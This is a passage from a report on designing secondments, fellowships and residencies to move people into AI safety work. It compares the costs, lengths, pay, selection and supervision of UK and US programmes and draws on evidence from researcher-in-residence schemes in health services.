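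The loss discourages lending because the home organisation bears it immediately, while the benefits come later and go partly to others. A head of research who releases the £180,000 employee has £42,000 less to spend and loses two days of work a week. The employee may soon take the new government contacts to another job, and if the secondment improves AISI's tests, everyone benefits whether or not they paid for it. The head of research may well refuse, even when the public would gain far more than the organisation would lose.

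Small non-profits find the cost hardest to bear. A group of ten people may not have £42,000 to spare, and it may also have to take on fewer newcomers if the seconded employee supervises them. A large AI company can easily afford £130,000 and probably cares more about losing an engineer with scarce skills for two days a week.

A low ceiling also affects who applies. Universities can still lend staff at little or no loss, so a scheme may fill all its places without attracting anyone who has worked on training the largest AI models. Nobody seems to have counted the employers who refuse because of pay. The three former fellows featured in DSIT's brochure came from two universities and QinetiQ. That fits this account, but three people chosen for publicity are weak evidence.

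### Who could cover the gap

The host could reimburse more than the £75,000 in the example, which is close to the highest base salary in AISI's *Expression of Interest* for technical staff (£74,605). With the technical allowance, AISI's highest full salary is £145,000. Reimbursing at that rate would cut the home organisation's loss from £42,000 to £14,000. AISI also contributes 28.97 per cent of base salary to an employee's pension, which is about £21,600 on the highest base salary. Reimbursing that too would cut the loss to roughly £5,400.

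Most of the gap in this example comes from reimbursing a secondee at ordinary civil-service rates when AISI already pays its own specialists much more. For a host with the budget, the simplest remedy would be to raise the rate, although the department might need extra approvals. Other departments without such an allowance would find a higher rate harder to justify.

A research funder could pay instead. UKRI's *Sector transition* offers academics 18-month policy fellowships, and UKRI, the national research funding body, covers 80 per cent of the full economic cost. For a core fellowship at the maximum of £180,000, it pays £144,000, leaving £36,000 to find elsewhere. The full economic cost normally includes overheads such as buildings, so the university may lose less than £36,000 in cash. The British Academy funded its placements jointly with BRAID, a publicly funded programme on responsible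 AI. Such funders mostly support academic researchers, so they do little for employees of companies or safety non-profits.

A charitable foundation could cover the £42,000 for people whom research funders don't support. With the host paying the other £30,000, this would put an expensive specialist in government two days a week for a year. But private money in government causes its own problems, and privately funded IPA staff have already prompted a congressional inquiry.

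The home organisation could accept the loss. An AI safety non-profit may decide that its researcher will do more good at AISI than in its own office, and count the £42,000 as part of the cost of its work. It should make that decision openly with its funders, because they gave the money for something else.

The two organisations could also exchange staff. Civil Service Careers' *GovXchange programme* includes job swaps between people in similar roles at similar levels. If the host in the example reimbursed £30,000 and also lent an official for two days a week, at the same £75,000 rate, the home organisation would get another £30,000 worth of work. Its loss would fall to £12,000, provided it had a real use for the official. A policy group might have enough suitable work, but a team that trains AI models probably wouldn't.

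The secondee could also take a pay cut for the year. But a scheme that relied on pay cuts would lose many of the people it was meant to reach, because keeping their salary is a large part of why they would prefer a secondment to a government job.

### How many days a week

A part-time secondment lets a professor keep a laboratory running or a manager stay in charge of a team. DSIT (2025) asked for two to three days a week in the previous round of its fellowship. A template agreement from the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office (FCDO, 2026) sets the fellow's time at 0.4 of the hours in their home contract, which is two days a week for someone who works full time. It also requires an agreed number of days each month in the London or East Kilbride office. Without such a clause, the secondee may be away from the office when the host needs them at an important meeting.

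Two days a week for a year is 4.8 months of full-time work. If the secondee spends the first two months waiting for accounts and permissions, only four months of that work remain. A host that can't give quick access should ask for more days or a longer placement.

Part-time secondments also suit only some kinds of work. Asiya Khan, the Plymouth academic who moved to AISI part time when DSIT reorganised its teams, found government fast-paced after the "steady and slow" pace of academia. She led several projects with external consultants. One, with a university, developed ways to record risks from autonomous robots, and another assessed other countries' laws to protect people online. Such projects suit a part-time expert because the consultants can continue between the expert's working days. Cui and colleagues recommend using the IPA in a similar way, to bring in academics who can help agencies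 supervise contractors whose technical work officials can't easily judge.

A secondee who works two days a week is poorly suited to testing models just before release, because the developer is unlikely to delay a launch until the secondee is back. Khan's move to AISI also shows why the agreement should name the work as well as the team, so that the secondee and the home organisation know what they can still expect if a reorganisation dissolves the team.

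### How long it should last

Most of the British schemes last about a year. The DSIT, Turing and British Academy placements last 12 months, the Digital Secondments Programme offers six to 12, and UKRI's policy fellowships last 18. All of them fit within the two years that a department can approve by itself. The IPA's limit of four years, including an extension, gives an assignee time to finish a larger programme.

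The home organisation has to plan for the wait before a placement as well as the placement itself. Applications for the 2026/27 DSIT Fellowship closed on 6 May 2026, with fellows due to start in the autumn once background checks were complete. An employer that agreed in May therefore had to keep its plans flexible for some months before the fellow left, and then for another year.

A secondment can also be tied to a particular programme. In May 2024, the University of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) announced that its researcher Shahar Avin would join AISI on secondment to lead a new grant programme for research on protecting society from AI risks such as deepfakes and cyberattacks. Avin was a senior research associate at CSER and had previously worked at Google, according to the government's announcement, *Tech Secretary unveils £8.5 million research funding set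 to break new grounds*.

AISI had a good reason to fill this job with a secondee. A new grant programme needs someone who knows the researchers in the field, especially while the institute is choosing topics and judging the first proposals. But AISI planned to develop the best proposals into long-term projects, which could easily outlast a secondment. Avin led the programme with Christopher Summerfield, a research director at AISI, so a second person there knew it from the start. A host without such a colleague should arrange the handover before the secondee arrives.

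The best length therefore depends on the task and on how soon the secondee can start useful work. Six months full time may be enough to design a set of tests or review a computing contract. A secondee who supervises newcomers should stay at least as long as the newcomers do. A longer secondment also costs the home organisation more. In the example above, the £42,000 loss becomes £84,000 if the placement runs for two years.

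### Duties on return

The agreement should guarantee that the secondee can return to their job or an equivalent one, and say what happens if the home organisation closes or reorganises during the placement. Government Digital and Data asks the secondee and the home organisation to keep in regular contact and discuss the return in advance. Afterwards, the parties review the secondment against its objectives, and the secondee can share what they learned with colleagues.

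Secondees must keep some of what they learned confidential after they return, and the government's Business Appointment Rules can restrict their work for up to two years. Those who go back to their previous role don't normally have to apply under these rules, because the secondment agreement should already have dealt with the risks. If an AI company lends a researcher to AISI, the parties therefore need to decide before the first day which models and documents the researcher can see.

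Some employers also want the person to stay for a time after returning. The NASA bill would require federal employees on loan to companies to remain in government afterward for twice the length of their assignment, so one year away would commit them to two years back. Such a rule protects the employer's investment, but it may put some people off, and an AI safety group competing for scarce staff could find it hard to impose.

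Home organisations may worry most that the host will keep the person. In Britain, a secondee to a government department normally has to win an open competition to become a permanent civil servant. The Civil Service Commission lets departments make staff permanent without one only if they are certain junior staff who came in through other exceptions to open competition. This gives the home organisation some protection, though the secondee can still apply.

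## Designing an internship or early-career fellowship

Unlike secondees, most newcomers have no job to go back to, so their placement has to help them get one, usually by giving them a finished project and a supervisor who can describe how they worked. The designer has to decide who chooses the project, how much supervision the newcomer gets, what the placement pays, where it happens and how long it lasts. Each choice limits the others. For example, a team project needs less supervision per person, but an employer learns less from it about each member.

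### Seven current programmes

The best-known programmes mostly train researchers. MATS, LASR Labs and the fellowships at Anthropic and OpenAI concentrate on technical work, although MATS also has tracks for policy, biosecurity and people who want to found organisations. GovAI's fellows study how governments and companies should manage AI. The Generator Residency is instead for junior generalists who want to run projects and organisations.

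Several of these programmes share a building in Berkeley. Constellation, a research centre there, runs the Astra Fellowship and, with an organisation called Kairos, the Generator Residency. It also has desks for OpenAI's fellows. Some Astra mentors come from OpenAI and Anthropic and take part through their companies' own programmes.

The table lists the terms of a recent round of each programme. Its sources include *MATS Winter 2027 applications are now open* and GovAI's *Summer Fellowship 2026, Research Track*.

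| Programme and round | Length | Project | Pay and computing | Place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS, winter 2027 | 12 weeks | Usually individual; fellow and mentor define it together | $6,400 a month, housing and meals; up to $16,000 a month for computing in technical work, $8,000 in other work | Berkeley or London |
| LASR Labs, summer 2026 | 13 weeks | Teams of three or four write a paper on a supervisor's project | £11,000 in total, food and travel | London |
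| GovAI, summer 2026 | 12 weeks | Individual; the fellow chooses the topic | £12,000 in total, weekday lunches and travel | London |
| Anthropic Fellows, 2026 | 4 months | Experimental work within the company's research priorities | $3,850 or £2,310 a week; about $15,000 a month for computing | Berkeley or London |
| OpenAI Safety Fellowship, 2026/27 | Nearly 5 months | A paper, benchmark or dataset in the company's priority areas | Monthly stipend; credits for using OpenAI's models | Berkeley or remote |
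| Constellation's Astra, January 2026 | 5 months | Research or strategy with a senior mentor | $8,400 a month; about $15,000 a month for computing in technical work | Berkeley |
| Generator Residency, summer 2026 | 11 weeks | Residents pitch their own projects and work alone or in groups | Stipend, housing and a project budget | Berkeley |

### Choosing and supervising the project

GovAI's fellows choose their own question with advice from a supervisor, after two weeks exploring the field. At LASR Labs, supervisors bring the projects. Newcomers spend a preparatory week criticising a handful of these projects, then state their preferences, and the staff form teams. MATS lies in between. According to *Applying to MATS*, most fellows work on an independent project that they define with their mentor in the early weeks.

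A newcomer who takes a supervisor's question can start sooner and gets better advice, because the supervisor knows the earlier work. The host is also more likely to have a use for the result. But the newcomer gets little practice at deciding what is worth studying, a skill that employers find scarce. Supervisors' current interests also shape what a whole cohort learns. Garg (2026), in *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships*, collected the projects on offer at MATS, SPAR and two similar programmes, and describes such projects as "more like a bet than a menu". For a new scheme, the preparatory week at LASR Labs looks like a good compromise, because newcomers practise judging projects and all end up with a question that someone there can supervise.

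GovAI and Astra promise weekly meetings with a supervisor. Longterm Wiki, a largely machine-written reference site, says MATS fellows get one to two hours of mentoring a week. If that is right, a fellow gets at most 24 hours of mentoring in twelve weeks, or 5 per cent of about 480 working hours. MATS, Astra and GovAI also employ research managers, who help with planning between meetings. Even so, the project has to be one that a newcomer can make progress on for days without help.

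Putting fellows in teams lets each supervisor guide more people. If each project takes two hours a week, a supervisor with eight hours a week can guide four people on individual projects, or 16 people in teams of four. Teams can also produce good work quickly. NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, accepted half of the papers from LASR Labs' spring 2025 cohort. But a supervisor who meets four people together may not know who had which ideas, and so can't write a very informative reference for any of them.

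### Money, computing and place

Stipends vary a lot, even within one city. In London, Anthropic pays £2,310 a week and GovAI £1,000. LASR Labs paid about £850 a week in summer 2026, and *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (Larkin, 2026) lists a stipend of £15,000 for its 2027 round, which is about £1,150 a week. A non-profit can't easily match an AI company and probably doesn't need to, but it does need to pay enough for people without savings to come. Free housing may matter more to them than a larger stipend, because they would otherwise have to find a deposit and a short lease in an expensive city.

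For technical fellows, computing now costs more than pay. At the Astra rates, a fellow receives $42,000 over five months and can spend about $75,000 on computing, or about $117,000 in total. Excluding the cost of offices, staff and travel, $1 million could support eight such fellows, or 23 who need no computing budget.

Fellows at the AI companies work largely outside the companies' systems. Anthropic's fellows mainly use openly available models and public interfaces, and OpenAI's have no access to internal systems. This makes the results easier to publish and reduces the company's security risk. But fellows don't learn to work in a large company's code, a skill that hiring managers interviewed by MATS Research said candidates lacked. Those managers suggested that other programmes could instead offer a shared computing cluster and a large common codebase, where fellows review and build on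 one another's changes as they would in a company.

Most of the seven programmes want people in the office, but a remote programme can take far more people. According to *the bar at MATS has raised every program for 4 years now*, a comment from MATS, SPAR accepted about 300 people in one round, roughly three times as many as MATS. The commenter says SPAR can grow more easily because it is remote, allows part-time work and pays no stipend. The commenter would also bet that the average SPAR participant's research has much less impact, but offered no data and allowed for other explanations. Remote work suits a first project but is a weaker choice for someone who needs to meet future employers and colleagues.

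Hosting fellows in an office also means arranging visas. GovAI can sponsor three-month visas, but successful applicants have to stay in the country where they apply for some time while they wait for the visa. GovAI plans to make its decisions in March for a June start. A scheme that decides in May for a June start will lose some people from abroad.

### How long it should last

Hiring managers disagree about how long a placement should last. Some interviewed by MATS Research thought three months was too short to tell an independent researcher from someone who does well only under close supervision, because the two can look alike when a mentor corrects the plan every week. Other organisations suggested a four-week work trial, which they thought would let them screen four to five times as many people, though they accepted that it would produce less research.

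The estimate of four to five times is plausible but optimistic. A supervisor who takes two people at a time sees six a year over three rounds, the number MATS now runs. Running four-week trials back to back would fit 13 trials into a year and raise the total to 26 people, 4.3 times as many, but would leave no time for holidays or for choosing the next pair. With one free week after each trial, the supervisor would see 20 people, 3.3 times as many, and would have to explain the work from the beginning ten times.

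Employers and newcomers want different things from a placement. A four-week trial suits an employer who wants to see candidates at work before filling a vacancy. It does little for a newcomer who doesn't get the job, because people can rarely produce anything in four weeks to show the next employer. Few people can leave a job or a degree for such a trial, either. A programme with no jobs to offer therefore has little reason to run a four-week trial.

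A student can fit 10 to 13 weeks into a summer, which is enough time for a first project and a reference. Four or five months allow a larger experiment and more time to write it up. More than 80 per cent of the fellows in an earlier Anthropic cohort produced papers. A newcomer probably needs longer still to show independence, because the supervisor has to see what they do after the first idea fails, or how they choose the second project.

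Many programmes get round the problem by working in stages. After twelve weeks, MATS fellows can apply for another six to twelve months at $7,680 a month. The decision rests on the mentor's endorsement and a blind review of the fellow's work. About 75 per cent of fellows continue, so the typical placement lasts much longer than twelve weeks. According to *Applying to MATS*, the extension accounts for roughly 60 per cent of fellows' time in the programme. Astra's timetable for January 2026 also had two stages, three months and then a three-month extension, although Constellation advertised five months. *Astra Fellowship 2027* (Isaac O, 2026) again gives five months for the next cohort.

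More than 80 per cent of MATS fellows who apply for an extension get one, so the extension does more to develop fellows than to select among them. Organisers who want to identify independent researchers could fund fewer extensions and give them to fellows who propose a good next question of their own.

### Choosing among hundreds of applicants

Individual programmes report acceptance rates close to Zurek's figure of under 3 per cent. Pivotal, which runs a research fellowship, estimates its rate at 3.5 per cent in *Should I Apply to a 3.5% Acceptance-Rate Fellowship?*. A three-month programme in Cape Town with ten fellows accepted about 1 per cent of applicants, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Africa's First Cooperative AI Fellowship Draws to a Successful Close*. Larkin repeats an estimate of about 1.6 per cent for the Anthropic Fellows Program, compared with about 20 per cent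 for part-time remote programmes.

These rates make the field look somewhat harder to enter than it is, because the same people apply to many programmes. Someone with a 3 per cent chance at each of five programmes has about a 14 per cent chance (1 − 0.97⁵) of at least one offer if the decisions are independent. They aren't quite independent, since strong applicants tend to get several offers and weak ones none. Applying to another programme also takes little extra work. yeedrag (2025), in *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results*, advises polishing the MATS answers because most other fellowships ask similar questions.

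The first application takes a lot of time. One applicant, yeedrag, spent 22 hours applying to MATS, including four on the general form and 13 on applications to particular mentors, and got no offer. If all 2,203 applicants for MATS's summer 2026 round spent four hours on the general form, they spent about 70 hours in total for each of the 126 offers.

The most detailed evidence on what reviewers can learn from an application comes from *MATS fellow selection* (2026), an unsigned analysis of the programme's own application data from the same round. An AI model did much of the early assessment, first screening out people who clearly fell short and then scoring the rest against a set of criteria. *How many applicants made it to each stage?*, a part of the same analysis, shows that about 1,400 of the 2,203 applicants had left the process before mentors reviewed anyone. In the end, 5.7 per cent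 received an offer.

For technical applicants, half of the score came from research skills, 35 per cent from technical skills and 15 per cent from soft skills. The research score counted in full if the applicant's experience was directly relevant to the mentors' work, at 85 per cent if it was in a neighbouring area, and at 60 per cent if it was in a distant one. An excellent researcher from a distant field could therefore lose a fifth of the maximum total score before any mentor read the application. This rule works against MATS's stated aim of finding people whom other routes overlook.

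Even careful scoring of applications predicts little about how fellows will perform. Across three earlier cohorts, application materials explained between 8 and 34 per cent of the variation in mentors' later ratings of the fellows. The estimated ceiling in the analysis is about 25 per cent, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.5.

Suppose that 1,000 people apply for 30 places, and that scores and real ability both follow a bell curve with a correlation of 0.5. If the programme takes the 30 highest scorers, it admits about six of the 30 ablest applicants and rejects the other 24. A lottery would admit only about one of the 30 ablest, and most of the others admitted by score are still well above average. The true correlation is probably higher than 0.5, because MATS could measure it only among people it had already admitted, whose scores differ less than those of all applicants. At 0.7,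 about ten of the ablest 30 get in.

There is a little direct evidence that the early stages lose people whom mentors want. *Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?*, another part of the analysis, follows 14 applicants who failed the scoring stage but had another way in, mostly through one mentor's separate process. Mentors put eight of them on their lists of people to take. That mentor had picked most of the group, so the share among all rejected applicants is surely much lower.

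A standard coding test did worse than the overall score. In three cohorts, it predicted who got into MATS but not how well mentors later rated them. Part of the reason may again be that nearly everyone admitted had done well on it. MATS has since moved towards tasks closer to the work. *My MATS 11.0 application experience* describes a coding test for autumn 2026 about writing good evaluations of AI-generated output, and a second test in which applicants propose explanations for a fictional research result and decide what to check first.

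A new scheme can copy the parts of this selection process that need few resources. It can use the application form only to remove people who clearly can't do the job, then give the rest a short task drawn from the host's real work. GovAI pays applicants for its work test, which helps those who can't afford to do it unpaid. The scheme should also encourage people to reapply. MATS regularly admits people who have applied several times before, and doesn't count earlier rejections against them.

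### Why places stay empty

A programme can have a hundred applicants for every few places and still leave some places empty. Zurek suggests that one reason, for policy fellowships, may be the difficulty of finding applicants who meet even the basic requirements. Many policy jobs require people to live in Washington or Brussels, and some require a particular citizenship or a degree in law or policy, so even a large applicant pool can contain very few people who could take such a job after the fellowship.

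Places may go unfilled because each is tied to a particular supervisor, and the strongest applicants may want to work on something else. Organisers may also prefer an empty place to a bad choice, since they can keep the stipend for the next round. Late refusals probably leave some places empty too, since the best applicants hold several offers.

Some programmes turn away applicants their mentors wanted. In summer 2026, MATS mentors listed 189 applicants they were willing to take. MATS made 126 offers and put the other 63 on a waiting list. Some of those 63 could probably have filled empty places at other programmes.

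*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* proposes several low-effort ways to help applicants who met a programme's standard but were rejected for lack of room. The programme could tell them so. It could also invite another programme's near misses straight to interview, or share a database of them, since many application forms already ask for permission to pass on details. *AI fellowship rejection letter templates and lessons* recommends at least two versions of the rejection letter, each with useful next steps. A letter takes almost no effort, but the applicant still has to start again, perhaps with another 22 hours of forms. A direct invitation to interview saves most of that work, so I expect it would fill the most places.

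### After the placement

A programme can also do more to help participants after their project ends. Astra helps fellows find jobs at participating organisations and advises those who want to start their own. Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean began work at Astra on what became *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of rapid AI progress, and then helped to found the AI Futures Project. The Generator Residency lets selected residents continue for three months, and its organisers hope to find jobs within a year for most of those who want one. According to Larkin, its first round has already led to two new programmes, including a paid fellowship for senior security professionals.

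Hiring managers asked MATS Research for a standard mentor evaluation of each fellow's research taste, speed, communication and independence. Four separate scores would probably add less information than they seem to. In the MATS data, mentors who already rated fellows on several qualities mostly gave each fellow high marks for all of them or low marks for all of them, and a single overall impression accounted for 60 to 70 per cent of the differences in their ratings. An employer would learn more from a short account of what the fellow did when an experiment failed and how much help they needed.

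### Placements inside government

Several programmes train people for policy work without putting them in a government office. GovAI's *DC Summer Fellowship 2026 Wrap-Up* (2026) describes research projects done in Washington under expert guidance. The Federation of American Scientists' *Meet the Fellows Exploring Public Policy at the AI Frontier* (2026) describes fellows who work through a think tank on subjects such as how the government should evaluate advanced AI models. Such projects can produce useful proposals that a newcomer can publish.

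The hiring managers interviewed by MATS Research thought that taking part in a real policy process was far more valuable than doing a policy project in isolation. They recommended placements with congressional offices, agencies and think tanks, where newcomers build relationships and see how officials work. The argument is convincing, although nobody seems to have compared the later careers of fellows who did placements with those of fellows who did isolated projects.

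Suppose a senator's office is drafting a clause that would require AI companies to report serious incidents. Someone writing a paper can spend three months comparing definitions of "serious" and may never find out whether an official read it. A fellow in the office learns within a week that a second committee has to agree, that the agency that would receive the reports has nobody to read them, and that a senator from the other party would support a narrower clause. The fellow then has two days to cut twelve pages of analysis to one. If the narrower clause passes, the fellow has also seen what a partial win looks like and who made it possible.

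This only works if the host gives the newcomer real work. A legislature or agency that wants a useful fellow has to provide:

- a decision that the office expects to make during the placement, with part of the work reserved for the fellow;
- a supervisor who is an official, has time each week and explains why the office rejected a draft;
- a seat in meetings, including some with other offices;
- accounts and permissions on the first day, or work the fellow can do without them.

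Few offices have someone who can check technical claims about AI. A non-profit partner can supply a second mentor to do this, as long as the office decides what the fellow may share. The two mentors should agree early on which of them sets the fellow's priorities, because a newcomer can't easily refuse either.

Timing matters more for a policy placement than for a research project, which can start in any month, because bills move when the legislature sits. Congress is usually in recess in August, so a fellow who works there from June to August may have little to do in the last month. A twelve-week placement may also cover only one stage of a bill. A fellow at an agency that has to publish guidance by a fixed date can see more of the process in the same time.

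Much of a ministry fellow's work will also stay confidential, so they may have only a job title to show employers, whereas a LASR Labs fellow can show a paper. The host should agree with the fellow at the start which documents they can mention, and promise a detailed reference from the supervising official.

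## Designing a residency for experienced researchers

A newcomer takes a placement to get a project and a supervisor. An established researcher already has a research agenda, and often a job, and comes for what they lack, such as colleagues who work on the same problem, confidential data, large amounts of computing power, or models that the public can't use. The host therefore spends less time on teaching and more on permissions, contracts and introductions. It also gives up some control, because a resident who works only on the host's projects is effectively a temporary employee. When the residency ends, the researcher needs either to return to their old job or to have funding to continue.

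If the host is short of supervisors and also wants the resident to supervise newcomers, the hours set aside for this come out of the resident's own research time.

### The MATS Residency

In August 2026, MATS opened applications for a residency alongside its fellowship for newcomers. It plans to take up to 30 residents a year over three intakes and to make its first offers in late December 2026, so the residency has no results yet.

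Residents receive a salary of $155,000 to $285,000, depending on track, experience and location. A MATS fellow's stipend of $6,400 a month would come to $76,800 over a year, so a resident is paid between two and almost four times as much. Salaries alone for thirty residents would cost between $4.65 million and $8.55 million a year. MATS sets no advance limit on computing and decides how much to provide based on what the research needs. Residents have to spend at least a third of their time in its offices in Berkeley, London or Washington. They can get up to $25,000 towards moving, including the costs of a partner and children, which matters more to people in mid-career than to most students.

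MATS's *Bridge, Anchor, and Incubation* describes three tracks. Bridge lasts 6 to 24 months and is for people with a strong record elsewhere who want to move into AI safety. MATS hopes to attract professors, cybersecurity specialists, epidemiologists and experts in liability law, among others. Those new to the field start with an orientation week, and staff at a "Placement Desk" track job openings and write referral letters. Academics can use Bridge for a sabbatical of up to two years, normally full time, so of the three tracks it best suits someone who intends to return to a post.

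Incubation also lasts 6 to 24 months and is for individuals or teams who want to start a new line of research or an organisation. MATS asks them to describe what they will test in the first 90 days and what evidence would make them change or stop the project. After the first 12 weeks they attend a workshop on funding.

Anchor offers a staff research job to people who might otherwise start a doctorate or take a postdoctoral post. MATS announced it as a two-year role, although its guide to the tracks says one to two years. It suits people who know AI safety well and have a research programme that no existing group would take on. Engineers and policy practitioners can apply without academic publications. They need evidence that they have independently made progress on an open-ended problem, and two referees who have supervised or evaluated their work.

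A doctoral student gets a qualification, and a postdoctoral researcher often works on a professor's grant. An Anchor resident gets no qualification, but earns much more than most doctoral students, chooses the research question, and can call on computing and operations staff without having to manage a team. The lack of a qualification may not matter to someone who wants to stay in non-profits or industry, but someone who hopes to become a professor will probably still need a doctorate and will start it two years later.

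MATS reviews residents on all tracks every 12 weeks, so a two-year resident would have about eight reviews. This schedule is poorly suited to the Anchor track, which is for work that may take years to produce results. A researcher who expects a review in March may choose a problem that will look good by then. Anchor residents also have a larger review after 12 months. A host that copies this timetable could use the 12-week reviews to fix problems with computing or collaborators, and decide only at the yearly review whether the resident should continue.

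MATS advises applicants whose main obstacle is money or computing power to consider a grant instead, and other hosts could give the same advice. A grant is cheaper to run and doesn't require anyone to move, so a residency makes sense only if the researcher needs the host's people or premises.

### Shorter visits and government posts

PIBBSS and Iliad ran a mathematics residency in London in early 2026 that lasted only six weeks. Both organisations support research on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. PIBBSS's *Research Residency 2026* lists 35 possible topics, from causality to voting theory, and residents can develop their own direction with a mentor. The main product is a research proposal, which Iliad then helps residents submit to funders to seek another 6 to 24 months of support. The stipend is $6,000 to $15,000, or $1,000 to $2,500 a week,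 compared with roughly $3,000 to $5,500 a week at MATS.

Six weeks is enough for a mathematician to find out whether their methods apply to AI, and few academics need a sabbatical to be away that long. Such a short residency works because the residents need hardly any permissions, whereas a visitor to a ministry might wait more than six weeks for a computer account.

Meridian, a research centre in Cambridge, hosts visitors for 3 to 12 months. Meridian's *Visiting Researcher* lists a workspace, regular meetings with a research manager and help with publication, but no stipend, so the residency probably suits people who already have a grant or a salary. One visitor from autumn 2025 particularly recommended a stay to independent researchers, and mentioned help with grant writing and finding collaborators. Meridian also accepts recent graduates of programmes for newcomers, so not all its visitors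 are experienced.

In the United States, the National Academies' *NRC Research Associateship Programs* have placed guest researchers in federal laboratories since 1954. The programme accepts senior scientists, but NIST takes only postdoctoral applicants who are US citizens, according to the National Academy of Sciences' *NRC Research and Fellowship Programs*. In 2021, NIST required applicants to have held their doctorate for less than five years and limited appointments to two years. An established professor who wants to work at NIST's CAISI would therefore need another route, such as an assignment under the IPA.

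Only one CAISSI team, Applied Systems, lists the associateships, which narrows the scheme further. That team studies how people use AI in real work and whether AI tests measure what they should. NIST assigns the testing of unreleased models to another team, Frontier Assessment. The National Academies also warn that people who are, or recently were, affiliated with an agency may be ineligible to join it, which could exclude some of the researchers who know the host best.

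GovAI has an early idea for a senior visitor programme, meant to give experienced people a clearer route in. Its job advert *Talent Program Manager*, with an October 2026 deadline, lists the programme among the projects that the new manager might pilot in the first year. GovAI wants the manager to test whether each new route works better than the alternatives, so a pilot could produce the kind of comparison that the field lacks.

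| Programme | Length | Pay | What should follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS Bridge | 6 to 24 months | $155,000 to $285,000 a year across the tracks | A job in AI safety, or a return to a university with a new agenda |
| MATS Anchor | 1 to 2 years | As above | An independent research programme |
| MATS Incubation | 6 to 24 months | As above | A new research agenda or organisation |
| PIBBSS and Iliad | 6 weeks | $6,000 to $15,000 in total | A grant for 6 to 24 months |
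| Meridian | 3 to 12 months | None advertised | Publications, collaborators or a move into the field |
| NRC associateship at CAISSI | Up to 2 years under the 2021 rules | A federal stipend | The associate's next research post |

### What health services have found

Health services have used researchers-in-residence for much longer, mostly to help staff evaluate their own work and make better use of research. Few of the many studies can show what difference the residents made. Kneale, Stansfield and colleagues (2024), in *The implementation of embedded researchers in policy, public services, and commercial settings*, found 229 evaluations of researchers who worked inside another organisation, more than half of them in health. Only two were randomised trials. One tested several measures together, and the other paired social work students with their instructors, so neither shows what an experienced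 resident achieves. Another 105 evaluations contained only descriptions or reflections.

Marshall, Davies and colleagues (2022), in *Optimising the impact of health services research on the organisation and delivery*, examined 45 British schemes and followed four of them closely for a year, but couldn't say whether the benefits reliably appear or what they cost. They found that schemes often paid more attention to placing the researcher inside the host organisation than to what the two would produce together.

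In one well-documented case, two mid-career researchers from the University of Plymouth joined an organisation that runs both hospital and social care in Torbay and South Devon. *Reflections on the Researcher-in-Residence model co-producing knowledge for action*, by Gradinger, Elston and colleagues, describes the first two years, from April 2016. The residents, both part time, surveyed 80 people they had worked with, and 50 replied. Of those, 53 per cent saw a great or moderate effect on their use of evidence, 44 per cent on strategy or culture, and 39 per cent on operations and planning.

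The residents helped design the survey, partly to make the case for more funding, and sent it only to people who had already engaged with them. These are good reasons to expect flattering answers. But even if everyone who didn't reply saw no effect, about a third of the 80 recipients reported at least a moderate improvement in their use of evidence.

The two residents took 6 to 12 months to settle in, although other resident researchers recommend allowing at least three months. Their plan to evaluate four areas of work and study the whole system proved too much, and after a year they cut it to one district and two services. Executives mainly wanted to know whether the new model of care worked, and the first annual report disappointed them because the outcomes would take several years to measure. The organisation nevertheless kept the residents for another two years.

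*Embedding Researchers into Local Government Public Health Teams* (Kneale, Edwards and colleagues, 2025) compared 23 English local authorities that hosted researchers with the other 129 that have public health duties. It found no detectable effect on publications. The hosts won research funding at about three times the rate of the others in 2022, but they had also published more before the scheme began, so they may already have been better at research. Publications and grants can also take years to appear, and they leave out much of what embedded researchers do.

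In Kent, a university placed a researcher in a county council, and the council placed one of its staff in the university. For *Facilitators and challenges to implementing a researcher-in-residence model to build research capacity*, Smith, Charles and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight people who had worked as residents or helped to run the partnership. The interviewees thought the council's resident was essential, because this person knew how the council worked and heard about discussions that outsiders missed. All eight were judging their own project, but their explanation is convincing because the university's residents had struggled to get access by themselves.

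The information on what happens to residents afterwards is better, but it covers people at an earlier career stage. Canada's Health System Impact Fellowship places recent PhDs in health organisations for two years. Kasaai, Thompson and colleagues (2023), in *Early Career Outcomes of Embedded Research Fellows*, traced 87 former fellows, all of whom had jobs. Of these, 37 per cent worked for universities and 22 per cent for their former host organisation. The programme selects strong candidates and the study had no comparison group, so these figures can't show how many would have found similar jobs anyway.

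### What carries over to AI safety

The health evidence is most relevant to residencies in ministries, regulators and other hosts that don't mainly do research. Officials there, like the executives in Torbay, may want an answer before the researcher can responsibly give one. A resident at MATS or Meridian has much less to explain, because most people there are researchers too.

A researcher placed in government probably also needs time to settle in, so a ministry should plan for a longer stay or choose someone who has already worked with its staff.

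A team in Torbay could study the same health care service for several years, but an AI developer may replace a model before a resident has permission to use it. So the resident should choose a question that will still matter for the next model, such as how to tell whether a system behaves differently when it is being tested.

Measures of success don't carry over so easily. The health residents were there to improve the host's work, so it made sense to ask the host's staff whether the residents had done so. But a resident with an independent agenda may produce a method that other organisations use and the host doesn't, and a survey of the host's staff would miss that.

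### No partner inside the host

An institution can agree to a residency without anyone inside it expecting to work with the visitor. Of 16 job descriptions that Kneale and colleagues collected for the local authority scheme, only seven named a definite or likely host, and only two included supervision by people from both organisations. One read like an advert for a clinical trials nurse, which suggests that nobody in the host's public health team had thought about the job.

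The problem is often visible in the offer letter, which names a department but no person. It may also become clear after a month, if the resident is still explaining who they are. In Kent, where most council staff worked from home, one resident complained to Smith and colleagues of "a lack of anybody knowing who we are despite saying it 500 times".

Before advertising the residency, the host should name a colleague who works on related questions and a senior sponsor who can get decisions made. At Torbay, the head of quality improvement worked with the residents and the deputy medical director sponsored them. If no colleague wants to work with a resident, the host probably has no real use for one.

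### No access to the material

A researcher who comes for confidential data but ends up working with public data could have done the same work without a residency. In Torbay, honorary contracts gave residents access to all services and data, as well as the email addresses and badges that made staff treat them as insiders. An AI company is unlikely to give a visitor this much access, because it has to protect its trade secrets and security. Approval from senior leaders may not be enough to secure access. One manager at the Kent council refused to let a resident work with a team, although the council was a partner in the scheme.

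An offer that leaves access "to be arranged" is an early sign of trouble. The agreement should list each dataset, model and computer system the project needs, who approves access to it and by what date. The resident should start only when the essential items work, and should have a second project that needs only public models. Delay does the most damage to short visits, because three lost weeks are half of a six-week residency but about 3 per cent of a two-year one.

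### Two full jobs at once

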